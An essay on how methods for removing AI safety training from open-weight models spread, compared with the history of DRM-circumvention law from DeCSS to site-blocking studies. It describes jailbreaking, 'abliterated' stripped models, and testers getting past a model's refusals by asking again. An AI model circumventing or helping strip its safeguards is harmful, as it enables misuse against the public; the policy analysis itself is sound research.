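# How methods for removing AI safeguards spread, and whether anti-circumvention law can slow them

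## AI safeguards, digital locks and the laws that protect locks

Safeguard removal means altering an AI model so that it stops refusing requests that its developer considers harmful. Developers such as DeepSeek and Meta publish some of their models as files that anyone can download and change. Some people who remove safeguards publish their method, others publish software that carries it out, and others publish the altered model. Lawmakers faced a similar problem with digital locks on films, games and books. Since about 2000, the United States, the European Union and many other countries have banned breaking these locks and supplying tools to break them. Those bans have been in force long enough to provide some evidence of whether law can slow the spread of a technique that people copy at almost no cost.

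### Open-weight models and safety training

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes weights as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A developer can keep the weights private, so that customers reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. If the developer publishes them instead, the result is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on their own hardware, alter and pass on. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples, and OpenAI released two such models in August 2025. The term is narrower than "open source" because most of these developers keep their training code and data private. Open weights allow people to keep sensitive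 data on their own machines, outside researchers to look for flaws, and small organisations to adapt models they could not have afforded to train.

Training on huge collections of text gives a model a broad range of knowledge, some of it dangerous. Developers then add safety training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as for help building a bomb. In the most common form, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they rated highly more likely. Developers also attack their own models with trick prompts and train them to resist. Safety training changes what the model will output much more than what it has learned. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give a terrorist, from its disposition,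 which determines how much of that help it provides.

A company that keeps its model's weights private can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. These safeguards are separate from the weights, so a user can run an open-weight model without them. Refusal training stays in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models.

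A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. When someone finds a flaw in a closed model, the company repairs the one copy that everybody uses. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but cannot make anyone install it, and the old file still works. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their own copies, but not those on private disks, which their owners can upload elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because, once the weights are out, the risk crosses borders and nobody can reverse it.

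Safeguard removal differs from jailbreaking, which means tricking an unaltered model with a prompt, for instance by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Jailbreaks also work on closed models, but the user has to repeat the trick in each new conversation, and the developer can train the next version against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, which attackers still win often. Safeguard removal requires access to the weights, but one person has to do it only once, because every copy of the altered file carries the change. The product is a stripped model, which its makers often label "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Guardrails Under Test* explains that "abliterated" blends "ablation" and "obliteration". Removal can also damage the model, so a stripped copy may perform worse than the original.

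Permanently removing a model's safeguards matters more for spread than jailbreaking it. When a jailbreak stops working, its users have to find another, but people can keep using a stripped model without knowing how it was made.

### The encrypted DVD

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that restricts how people can use a copyrighted file or device. An encrypted DVD, for example, holds a film in scrambled form. A DVD player unscrambles the film as it plays, using secret keys that the player's manufacturer obtains under a licence. The licence sets conditions, including limits on copying. Someone who only copies the files from the disc to a computer gets scrambled data that will not play.

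The lock on a film disc has a weakness because every player must contain what it takes to open it, or buyers couldn't watch the film. A person who extracts a key, or works out how the scrambling operates, can write a program that unlocks other discs of the same kind. Once unscrambled, the film is an ordinary video file that plays anywhere and can be copied without limit.

As with the decrypted video file, every further copy of a stripped model lacks the restriction. But unlike DVD encryption, which controls a buyer's access to the film, safety training does not restrict access to an open-weight model, because the developer has already released the whole file. Whether a court would treat safety training as a lock at all is a separate legal question.

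### How the bans arose

Copyright owners in the 1990s feared that the internet would let strangers make perfect copies, quickly and anonymously, so they wanted technical locks and laws to protect them. Marybeth Peters, then Register of Copyrights and head of the US Copyright Office, put the case to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In *Statement of Marybeth Peters* (1997), she conceded that any protective device "can in turn be defeated by someone else's ingenuity." The law was meant to back up locks that everyone expected to fail sometimes. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2018), Congress wanted both to deal with internet piracy and to encourage owners to release their works in the new digital formats. So a ban that leaves many locks broken has not necessarily failed on its own terms, if publishers felt safe enough to sell online.

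The international rule came first, in December 1996, when a Geneva conference hosted by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty. Article 11 obliges countries to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against the circumvention of the technological measures that authors use to protect their rights (WIPO, 1996). The article does not mention tools for circumvention, and according to Peters, the negotiators chose broad language so that each country could decide exactly what to prohibit.

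The United States carried out the treaty through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, whose section 1201 is the best-known anti-circumvention law. The European Union followed in May 2001 with *Directive 2001/29/EC*. A directive instructs member states to pass their own laws, and this one called for common protection against both circumvention and the supply of devices, products and services for it.

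### Banning the act and banning the tools

Anti-circumvention law bans both breaking a digital lock and supplying the means to break one, which is known as trafficking. Section 1201, as set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids anyone to "manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide, or otherwise traffic in" circumvention technology, including services and components. Whether something counts as a circumvention tool depends on its design, commercial uses and marketing, so an ordinary computer is not banned just because somebody uses it for circumvention.

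The American statute also distinguishes two sorts of lock. An access control keeps people from reaching a work at all, while a copy control stops them from copying it or otherwise infringing the owner's rights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Study* summarises the result:

| | Breaking the lock | Supplying tools to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Banned | Banned |
| Copy control | Not banned by section 1201 | Banned |

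The gap in the table is deliberate. American law permits some copying without the owner's consent as "fair use", for example in criticism or teaching, and a ban on bypassing copy controls would have taken that freedom away. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* reports that Suno, an AI music company, makes this argument in a current court case, and Peters gave much the same explanation in 1997. As a result, a person may lawfully bypass a copy control to make fair use of a film, but nobody may lawfully sell that person a program made for that purpose.

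Article 6 of the European Union directive includes a mental element. It requires member states to protect against circumvention by a person who knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that they are doing it.

Legislators focused more on circumvention tools than on acts of circumvention because individuals who break locks at home are hard to find, and a judgment against one of them achieves little. Peters argued that "the conduct of commercial suppliers" would make circumvention happen on a large scale. European drafters also saw the main danger in companies that would make, sell, rent or advertise circumvention devices. American law had already set a precedent by banning "black boxes" for unscrambling cable and satellite television.

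Opponents replied that the treaty did not require a ban on tools, and that a device is neutral until someone uses it. Peters granted the first point but said that protection that applied only to individuals would be neither adequate nor effective. Older copyright law could not supply the missing protection against tools. In a 1984 case about Sony's video recorders, the Supreme Court had protected the makers of any copying device capable of substantial lawful use, and nearly every circumvention tool has some lawful use, if only on works whose copyright has expired.

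The statute also treats people who supply circumvention tools more strictly than people who use them. Congress delayed the ban on breaking access controls for two years after enactment, but did not delay the ban on trafficking in tools. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain users from the ban on breaking access controls, but these exemptions don't cover people who supply tools.

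This reasoning rested on the assumption that suppliers would be companies that are easy to sue and have assets to lose. The words "offer to the public" and "provide" also cover a volunteer who posts a free program, but the argument for going after suppliers is weaker when they are as numerous and as hard to find as the users.

### Knowledge, tools and finished products

"Circumvention" can spread in three forms, and a measure against one of them may leave the others untouched.

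Knowledge is an account of how to get past a lock, such as a research paper or a guide. To unscramble a film using a paper that describes a weakness in DVD scrambling, a reader has to understand the mathematics and write a working program, which few people can do. Stopping a paper works well only before publication, because afterwards readers remember and repeat what they read. Lawmakers have also been reluctant to stop publication. Section 1201 has an exception for encryption research, and one factor in deciding who qualifies is whether the researcher spread the findings in a way that advances the field or facilitates infringement.

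A tool is software that applies the knowledge. Writing a DVD decryption program takes an expert, but using it may take only a disc and a few clicks, so one skilled author can serve very many unskilled users. Intervention can target the author, the shop and the website that offers the download, as the trafficking ban does. Tools for removing AI safeguards also let unskilled people use an expert's work, though they still need a computer powerful enough to process the model.

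Circumvention produces a finished product, such as a decrypted film or a stripped model, that people can use without any skill in circumvention. Someone who downloads a stripped model can run it with the same software that runs the original. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that stripped versions circulate on the same public repositories as the originals and are just as easy to get. The obvious place to intervene is therefore the host, through a takedown, meaning removal after a legal notice or under the platform's own rules. Hosts do sometimes remove models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up.

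The forms also differ in how easily they can be replaced. Having a host delete a stripped model is the easiest intervention to carry out but also the easiest to undo, because anyone with the tool and the original weights can make another. If the tool disappears, a competent programmer can rebuild it from the published method.

### What it means to slow the spread

Since nobody can recall what has already spread, the realistic aim is to slow it. That word has three senses here.

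The first is a longer delay between the release of a protected film or model and the appearance of a version without the protection. This delay is valuable if someone uses it. AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", when defenders of computer networks can act before attackers obtain similar abilities without the same safeguards. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks and found them level with closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the lag had mostly been 6 to 10 months. Slower safeguard removal could lengthen the lag, but only where the safeguards obstruct misuse, and in these tests they hardly did. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

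Slowing the spread can also mean reducing the number of users, regardless of when a stripped model first appears. Many people who would try a stripped model if it were one click away will not search for one, let alone make their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal by hosting platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that a release cannot be rolled back but that halting downloads "can still slow proliferation." Neither publication quantifies the effect.

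The last sense is making removal harder and riskier for the most determined users, who keep looking after the first dead link. It can require more money, time and expertise, and carry a risk of prosecution. A takedown barely affects these users, because they need only one surviving copy. Changes to the model itself may hinder them more. AISI, EleutherAI (a non-profit research group) and the University of Oxford found that filtering harmful material out of a model's training data resisted hostile retraining more than ten times as well as defences added after training. An attacker then has to teach the model something it never learned, which takes more work than removing a refusal.

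## How tools for breaking DRM spread despite the ban

About a year after the United States banned trafficking in circumvention tools, a Norwegian teenager posted a free program that unlocked DVDs. Despite legal letters and lawsuits, hundreds of websites were offering the program within three months. A key to high-definition discs spread in much the same way in 2007. But in the same decade, film studios won court orders against two companies that sold DVD-copying software, and both products went off sale.

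### DeCSS and the suit against 2600

Hollywood studios began selling films on DVD in 1997. The discs were encrypted with the Content Scramble System (CSS). The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), an industry body, licensed CSS to makers of players on condition that they kept its workings secret. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), Jon Johansen, then fifteen, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms worked out how CSS operated from a licensed player in September 1999. They wrote DeCSS, a program that turned an encrypted disc into an ordinary video file, and Johansen posted it on his website. He later testified that he had wanted to watch DVDs on a computer running Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player at the time. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who heard the case, pointed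 out that DeCSS ran on Windows and that Johansen knew people could copy the unlocked films.

Some programmers anticipated that code for unlocking DVDs might be illegal to use, and they prepared for that. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) quotes a July 1999 discussion of the code on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers. One participant advised others to download it and "get it spread around as widely as possible", so that people could work with it even if using it turned out to be illegal. Another remarked that programmers who have seen an algorithm have no "forget" button.

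DeCSS appeared online on 6 October 1999, and the film industry's lawyers learned of it on 25 October. Between 4 and 23 November they sent 66 letters to website operators and internet providers demanding its removal, and about 25 of the sites came down. DeCSS disappeared from Johansen's own site around 8 November, but a link to it was back by 11 December. By the end of December, DVD CCA had found at least 118 web pages, in 11 American states and 11 countries, that had carried the program or a link to it, and about 93 of them still did.

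In January 2000 eight studios used the trafficking ban to sue Eric Corley, publisher of the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, and two other people, who settled. Corley's website had offered DeCSS since November. When Judge Kaplan issued a preliminary injunction on 20 January, Corley took the program down but kept a list of links to "mirrors", other sites that offered copies. He called this "electronic civil disobedience" and urged readers to create more mirrors. By July the list had nearly 500 entries. In August, after a six-day trial, Kaplan permanently barred *2600* from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to it. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his order and rejected Corley's free-speech defence.

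Corley's lawyers had argued that an order would be futile because DeCSS had already spread, and Kaplan admitted that this troubled him. In the same ruling he compared the spread of DeCSS to a contagious disease. Finding the first patient does very little to stop a disease once it passes from person to person, whereas an outbreak that comes from a poisoned well ends when the well is closed.

Kaplan issued the order even though DeCSS had already been widely copied. He reasoned that if wide copying excused a defendant, anyone who expected an injunction would rush to get others to copy the material first. He also noted that 2600 ran a busy website, so on any day it might supply DeCSS to someone who did not yet have it. An order against a popular site could plausibly reduce the number of people a program reaches, even with hundreds of mirrors online, but Kaplan had no measurements to show that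 it would. The studios had conceded that they had no direct evidence of any specific case in which someone decrypted a film with DeCSS and sent it over the internet.

Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, who was not a defendant in the New York case, and a Norwegian court cleared him of piracy in January 2003 (PBS, 2003). By then the program had been public for more than three years, so convicting him could not have taken it out of circulation.

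### Bunner and the lost secret

DVD CCA brought its own case in California, under trade-secret law instead of the trafficking ban. On 27 December 1999, it sued the operators of every offending website it could identify. One defendant was Andrew Bunner, a part-time Linux user who had republished DeCSS so that others could improve it and play DVDs on Linux.

The suit angered many programmers, and some tried to spread the code as widely as they could before trial. People went to the courthouse and handed out disks and fliers that supposedly contained it. Others printed parts of it on the backs of T-shirts or ran contests for new ways to distribute it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that helped to defend Bunner, later mentioned neckties as well (EFF, 2003). These stunts illustrated how hard it is to define what a court should ban. At the New York trial, David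 Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that a plain-English description conveys the same ideas as the program. He concluded that an order against the code alone was either too broad or too narrow, and Kaplan found the demonstration convincing.

The Californian trial judge ordered Bunner and the other defendants to stop posting DeCSS on 21 January 2000. He feared that refusing the order would encourage people who take trade secrets to post them "as quickly as possible and as widely as possible". According to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association v. Andrew Bunner* (2001), he would not forbid links because he considered them indispensable to the internet. The Court of Appeal threw out the order on free-speech grounds. The Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003) reversed that ruling and sent the case back to check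 whether the evidence had justified an injunction under trade-secret law.

In January 2004 DVD CCA tried to drop the case, a move that EFF's *DVD Descrambling Code Not a Trade Secret* (2004) described as a surrender. The appeal judges refused to dismiss the case and ruled for Bunner on 27 February. DVD CCA had first gone to court 82 days after DeCSS appeared, and the judges noted that hundreds of sites had posted the program before then. They reasoned that a trade secret has to be secret, so an injunction against disclosure could do nothing if there was "no secret left to protect".

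The California Court of Appeal's ruling was limited. The court was reviewing a preliminary order and did not finally decide whether Bunner had broken the law. It also accepted that a person who wrongfully takes a secret may still owe damages after the secret gets out. Another defendant, Matthew Pavlovich, was protected by his distance from California. EFF's *DVD-CCA v. Bunner and DVD-CCA v. Pavlovich* (2005) explains that, under the ruling in his case, Californian courts could not try an internet publisher whose only connection with the state was a general effect on industries there.

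Wide copying defeated DVD CCA's claim but did not help Corley. Trade-secret law protects information only while it remains secret, whereas section 1201 forbids offering a circumvention tool even if many other people already offer it. The studios therefore kept a legal remedy against anyone they could find and bring to court. Neither case made DeCSS hard to get. On the day of the Bunner ruling, EFF said the program had been available on thousands of websites for many years. EFF was not neutral, but the judges found no evidence that the information was still secret.

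### The disc key of 2007

HD DVD, a high-definition successor to the DVD, used a newer scheme, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). By the spring of 2007 websites were publishing a 32-character key that could help get past it. The body that licensed AACS began sending takedown letters on 17 April. EFF explained that the letters treated the number itself as a circumvention device, so that hosting it would violate the DMCA's trafficking ban. Most sites complied at first, according to a student project at Stanford University.

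The letters came to public attention on 1 May through Digg, a site where users' votes decided which news stories appeared on the front page. Digg deleted stories that contained the key and closed the accounts of people who posted it. Berkman Klein Center's *Digg's Battle Over DMCA* describes how users responded by voting up such stories until they filled the front page. At nine that evening Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, announced that Digg would stop deleting the stories, although he might lose the site as a result. Boing Boing's *Digg users revolt over AACS key* (2007) reported the next day that Google listed 36,000 pages with the key, most of them only a few days old. EFF later put the number of websites with the key in the hundreds of thousands and noted that it had inspired a song, a quiz and T-shirts.

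The letters worked for about two weeks, while few people knew about them. Once they became news, each deletion gave people a reason to post the key again, just as DVD CCA's lawsuit had given people a reason to repost DeCSS.

The revolt made the key impossible to suppress, but the page counts do not measure how many people unlocked a disc. A person who printed the key on a shirt was protesting, and probably had no plan to copy a film. The key was also useless without software that could apply it.

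It did not change the law either. Digg had chosen to risk a lawsuit to keep its users, according to Out-Law News' contemporary report, *Legal action could follow Digg's encryption key U-turn*. A site that depended less on its users' goodwill could have kept deleting posts containing the key.

### Companies that sold copying software

The studios did much better against businesses. 321 Studios, a Missouri company, sold programs for copying DVDs through retailers such as the American computer chain CompUSA. It estimated that it had sold about one million copies of the software, according to TV Technology's *Judge rules software for copying DVDs is illegal*. The company sued first, asking for a ruling that its product was lawful. Seven studios countersued to have the software withdrawn and to recover damages, according to eWeek's *DVD XCopy Maker Shuts Doors*.

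In February 2004 Judge Susan Illston ordered 321 Studios to remove the part of its software that unlocked protected discs or stop selling it. The company argued that customers had a right to make personal copies of films they had bought. Illston replied that "the technology itself" was at issue, so customers' lawful use was no defence for the manufacturer. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Bans Copying Software for DVDs* reported that the ban would take effect at the end of the following week. In March a New York judge reinstated a second injunction, which also barred 321 from moving its assets without court approval, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Federal Judge Reinstates Injunction Against DVD-Copying Software Manufacturer 321 Studios* (2004). The company closed later that year.

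RealNetworks, an established software company, believed it could lawfully sell a similar product. Unlike 321, it held a licence from DVD CCA to make software that decrypts and plays DVDs. Its program RealDVD cost $29.99 and let a buyer store films on up to five computers, Courthouse News Service reported. On 30 September 2008, the day RealDVD launched, RealNetworks asked one court to declare the program lawful, and the studios asked another to stop it.

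Judge Marilyn Hall Patel suspended distribution of RealDVD four days later. On 11 August 2009 she issued a preliminary injunction that covered RealDVD and any "substantially similar" product (Justia, *Realnetworks, Inc. et al v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. et al*). The licence did not help RealNetworks because, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009), she read it as requiring all of a disc's original protections to be in place whenever the film played.

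RealDVD had been on sale for only a few days, while DeCSS had been public for nine years. RealDVD only partly removed the limit on copying, since customers could use their copies on no more than five computers. The files that DeCSS produced had no such limit. The trafficking ban was more effective against RealDVD, the more restrained product, because it came from a company with an address, a licence and money to lose.

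### The darknet argument

Between the DeCSS rulings and the end of 321 Studios, four Microsoft engineers set out a general theory of why locks on films and music would fail. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a paper from 2002, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital material, from file-sharing networks to disks passed between friends. (The word now usually means hidden websites.) They derived the darknet from three assumptions:

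1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed work in a form that permits copying.
2. Users will copy works if it is possible and interesting to do so.
3. High-bandwidth channels connect users.

The first assumption can hold even if most users cannot break the lock, because an expert may break it or someone may leak the film before the publisher applies any lock. Given the other two assumptions, users then pass the unlocked copy to one another, so a single break or leak can supply everyone, including people who could not have broken the lock themselves.

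An expert's break can also spread if the expert shares the tool instead of the film. Biddle and colleagues described a scheme as prone to "break once, break everywhere" when the method that defeats one copy of a player or program also defeats all the others. CSS was their model of such a scheme.

CSS and AACS fit the first assumption. CSS had been on the market for about two and a half years when a teenager and two acquaintances broke it, and its more advanced successor, AACS, was broken too. These cases cannot prove that every lock will break, because a lock that nobody breaks leads to no takedown letters or lawsuits.

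The assumption about willing copiers also holds up well, although Biddle and colleagues noted that most people on file-sharing networks only downloaded files. On Gnutella, a network without a central server, a tiny fraction of the computers supplied most of the files. A darknet needs only a few people who share, and hundreds shared DeCSS. The theory leaves out why they did so. In the theory, legal action removes computers and connections from the network. With DeCSS and the AACS key, it also added them, because people who might never have cared about disc encryption copied the material in protest.

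Bandwidth was the weakest of the three assumptions at the time. The studios' expert in New York downloaded DeCSS in seconds and unlocked a film in 20 to 45 minutes. Preparing a version small enough to send took him another 10 to 20 hours, and swapping it for a copy of *The Matrix* took about six more. Even in 2002, Biddle and colleagues thought only "very determined or price-sensitive" people would download a film they could rent for a few dollars. So a small program could spread around the world while the films it unlocked still moved slowly. The AACS key was even smaller than DeCSS and could fit on a shirt.

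"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" predicted that nobody would put the "darknet-genie" back in the bottle, but it also called legal action the most powerful challenge to the darknet. It described how lawsuits and other legal action had closed the early music servers and then Napster, a file-sharing service with a central index. The paper also argued that the effectiveness of DRM depends on how fast copies spread. If every copy reached every interested person at once, even sophisticated DRM would be useless. If people shared only within small, isolated groups, even DRM that one break defeats everywhere would be highly effective, because somebody in each group would have to break it again. Real networks lie between these extremes, and the paper called for measurements of how quickly copies spread through them.

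The paper's commercial advice has held up less well. It predicted that a lock would make a legal product less attractive than a free copy, so a seller would probably earn more without one. That may have been right for music files, the paper's example. But encrypted DVDs evidently survived as a business even though experts could break the encryption at will. The paper itself called them a huge commercial success three years after DeCSS, and in 2009 the studios were still selling them and going to court to defend the encryption.

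321 Studios sold about a million copies of its software for copying DVDs, even though DeCSS was free on a great many websites in 2003. These sales also show that people don't always use the free tools available to them, so one break does not supply everyone. Some buyers had presumably never heard of DeCSS, and others may have wanted a product that was easier to use, came with support or looked legal because a well-known shop stocked it. A ban on commercial sale could affect these buyers.

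### What the ban kept off the shelves

Some sites removed their copies in response to letters and court orders. Most of the sites that received letters about DeCSS in November 1999 stayed up, and some of the people DVD CCA sued refused to take the program down, but others complied. 2600 removed DeCSS but kept its links. Bunner phoned DVD CCA's lawyer as soon as he received the complaint and said he would take his website down. Most of the sites that received the early AACS letters deleted the key. Copies remained plentiful, because each deletion removed only one and volunteers elsewhere, many of them abroad or anonymous, had already made more.

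Kaplan tried to limit access to the foreign sites indirectly, through a ban on linking. He wrote that the ban would matter mainly for sites that American courts might be unable to reach, since the studios could sue American sites directly. It could make a foreign copy harder to find, although people could still use search engines and word of mouth.

Commercial sellers had fewer ways to avoid enforcement than anonymous volunteers did, because they needed shops, advertising, bank accounts and a public name, all of which the studios could act against. Both 321 and RealNetworks also wanted to be lawful businesses, and asked a court to confirm that they were. After the court ruled against them, they could hardly carry on anonymously as volunteers could.

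The ban also shaped products that were never challenged in court. Hundreds of manufacturers had taken CSS licences by 2000, and the licence forbade equipment that supplied digital output for copying protected discs. A manufacturer that disliked this condition could have tried to build an unlicensed player from what DeCSS had revealed, but under the trafficking ban it would have risked the same kind of suit that 321 faced. It was also hard to take the licence and add copying afterwards, as Patel's decision against RealNetworks showed. The Los Angeles Times called that decision bad news for any manufacturer that hoped to make a video jukebox, a machine on which people could store their DVD collections.

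We can only guess how many more people would have copied films if such machines had gone on sale, since the court records contain no comparison with a market where they were legal. But copying software did become harder to get for people with no technical knowledge. At the start of 2004, they could buy a boxed program for copying DVDs at CompUSA. A year later, they had to learn that free tools existed, choose one and trust a stranger's download.

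## Where enforcement reduced circumvention and piracy

The DVD cases showed that a court could stop the sale of a product, but nobody measured how much this reduced film copying. Later evidence is better. Between 2011 and 2024, legal action stopped three well-known suppliers of tools for bypassing the locks on game consoles. Economists also measured how legal sales changed after authorities closed pirate sites, blocked them or threatened their users. Several found gains of about 6% to 36%, although one of the largest faded and the most detailed studies cover only a few months. Most of these studies are about action against pirated copies rather than against the tools used to make them.

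### Suppliers of console hacks

In January 2011 George Hotz, a hacker known as Geohot, released software that let owners of Sony's PlayStation 3 run programs that Sony had not authorised. He also posted an encryption key on his website. Sony sued him in federal court in San Francisco, and by 31 March the two sides had agreed to settle. Hotz consented to a permanent injunction, according to PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011). According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard legal publication, the injunction bars him from circumventing the security of Sony's products and from posting anything that would help others do so.

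Sony stopped Hotz in about three months, but it did not stop the spread of the material he had released. The Next Web's *Sony Settles Case with PS3 Hacker Geohot* (2011) reported that he had to take it down, and that many people considered this futile because the methods were already all over the internet. GamesBeat's *Sony settles PlayStation 3 jailbreaking case* reported that the lawsuit also exposed Sony's websites to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it fails. As with the AACS key, going to court made new opponents. Sony's lasting gain, which is hard to measure, was that a very capable hacker could no longer lawfully publish a way past its next security fix.

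Prosecutors went further against Team Xecuter, a group that developed and sold devices for playing pirated games on consoles such as the Nintendo Switch. The FBI arrested Gary Bowser, a Canadian living in the Dominican Republic, in 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced* describes him as the link between the hackers and their customers. He pleaded guilty to trafficking in circumvention devices and to conspiracy, and in February 2022 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison. According to TorrentFreak, a news site that covers file sharing, the government had asked for five years, partly to deter others from continuing the group's work, and his lawyers had asked for 19 months. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and, as Engadget's *Bowser sentenced to 40-month prison sentence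 for video game crimes* reported, another $10 million to settle a civil suit.

Bowser's arrest ended his own part in the trade. But prosecutors had also charged two other members of the group, one from France and one from China, and TechSpot reported that neither was in custody when Bowser was sentenced. Customers also kept the devices they had already bought. Prosecutors estimated that the group caused more than $65 million in losses, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Gary Bowser sentenced to over three years in prison over Switch hacks*, but that estimate doesn't measure how much the arrest prevented.

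Nintendo's quickest success came in 2024 against Yuzu, an emulator, or program that imitates a console so that its games run on an ordinary computer. In late February Nintendo sued Yuzu's developer, Tropic Haze, alleging that it had designed the program mainly to get past the Switch's encryption. According to Total Gaming Network, Tropic Haze took in roughly $30,000 a month through the crowdfunding site Patreon, and Nintendo alleged that it sold early access there to versions tuned for a new Zelda game. A week after the complaint, Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million, stop supporting Yuzu and its emulator for an older Nintendo console, and surrender its web address and circumvention tools, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

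GamesRadar+ reported that Yuzu's team told users it was taking down its code, Patreon accounts and chat servers. One day later, the developer of Drastic, another emulator for Nintendo games, made its paid app free. But Yuzu's code was open source, and TechPowerUp reported that two successors, Nuzu and Suyu, had already appeared. The settlement ended Yuzu's business immediately and permanently, but anyone with a copy of the program could keep using it. The successors would need programmers to keep it working with new games, and they didn't have Yuzu's income to pay them.

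### Closing sites and blocking them

None of these three cases has measurements of piracy from before and after enforcement. The best evidence of that kind comes from film. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier studies of enforcement and adds a new analysis of three rounds of website blocking in the United Kingdom.

The earlier studies seemed to contradict one another. After the American authorities closed Megaupload, a site that stored files for others to download, Hollywood's digital revenue rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. After the German authorities closed Kino.to, legal viewing did not rise, and new pirate sites replaced it. Danaher and colleagues attributed the difference to where the files were stored. Megaupload had more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material on its own servers, so its closure also broke the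 links on many other sites. Kino.to only listed links to files stored elsewhere, and those files stayed online.

| Action | Pirated files removed? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of Megaupload | Yes | 6.5–8.5% more digital film revenue |
| Takedowns of pirated e-books and removal from search results | Yes | 15% more sales of the titles concerned |
| Closure of Kino.to in Germany | No | No rise in legal viewing |
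| Dutch block of The Pirate Bay | No | No lasting fall in piracy |
| UK block of The Pirate Bay, 2012 | No | No lasting rise in legal viewing |
| UK block of 19 sites, 2013 | No | 8% more visits to paid streaming sites |
| UK block of 53 sites, 2014 | No | 7–12% more visits to paid streaming sites |

When a pirate site is blocked, a country's internet providers stop connecting customers to it, but the site keeps running. British courts ordered six providers, with 98% of the market between them, to block sites, so almost everyone lost access at about the same time and there was no unaffected group for comparison. Danaher and colleagues instead compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. Software on volunteers' computers recorded which sites they visited in the three months before and after each block. If the heavy users then turned to paid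 services faster than the others, the block was probably the reason, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed their habits at the same rate.

In 2014, visits to paid streaming services rose by a further 1.04% for each additional monthly visit a person had made to the blocked sites before the blocking. Across everyone affected, that adds up to a 7% increase. The 12% figure comes from repeating the calculation using only the people whom the software recorded in all seven months.

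The 2012 block had pushed people towards other pirate sites and towards virtual private networks, which get around a block by disguising the user's location. Danaher and colleagues concluded that blocking many sites works better because finding a new site, learning to use it and judging whether it is safe all take effort. They also considered whether a large round of blocks frightens people, but then visits to every kind of unblocked pirate site should have fallen in 2013. Visits to sites that stored files fell, but visits to torrent sites, through which users download from one another, did not. This fits the effort explanation, because many of the blocked sites had pointed users to stored files.

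These effects are real but small. The average affected person visited paid services 2.37 times a month after the 2014 block, and the block accounted for at most about a quarter of one visit. The 2013 estimate is less certain than the 2014 one, because the researchers had data only on ten groups of users, not on individuals, and because the rise in legal viewing fell just short of statistical significance under their strictest test. They had earlier put that rise at 12%, according to the Technology Policy Institute, but published it as 8%. The research centre behind the work receives money from the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, though the researchers say the association had no control over the study.

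### Warnings and lawsuits against users

The largest gains in Danaher and colleagues' review came from action against people who download. France's HADOPI law created a "three strikes" system that warned people accused of illegal file sharing and penalized those who continued. Digital music sales rose by about 25%. In Sweden, a 2009 law made it easier for copyright owners to take file sharers to court. Music sales rose by 36% but returned to normal after six months, when people saw that enforcement was lax.

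Sweden's experience suggests that users respond to the risk they perceive, which falls when the expected lawsuits don't come. A government could keep the risk credible by prosecuting more people, but Danaher and colleagues point out that pursuing ordinary users is expensive and unpopular, and that politicians no longer want to do it. A study of six countries with escalating warnings found no increase in cinema takings, perhaps because a cinema ticket is a poorer substitute for a pirated film than a paid download is for a pirated song.

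In the United States, the music industry's highly publicised lawsuits made individuals share fewer files, but most of the music remained available on file-sharing networks.

### Denuvo and the first twelve weeks

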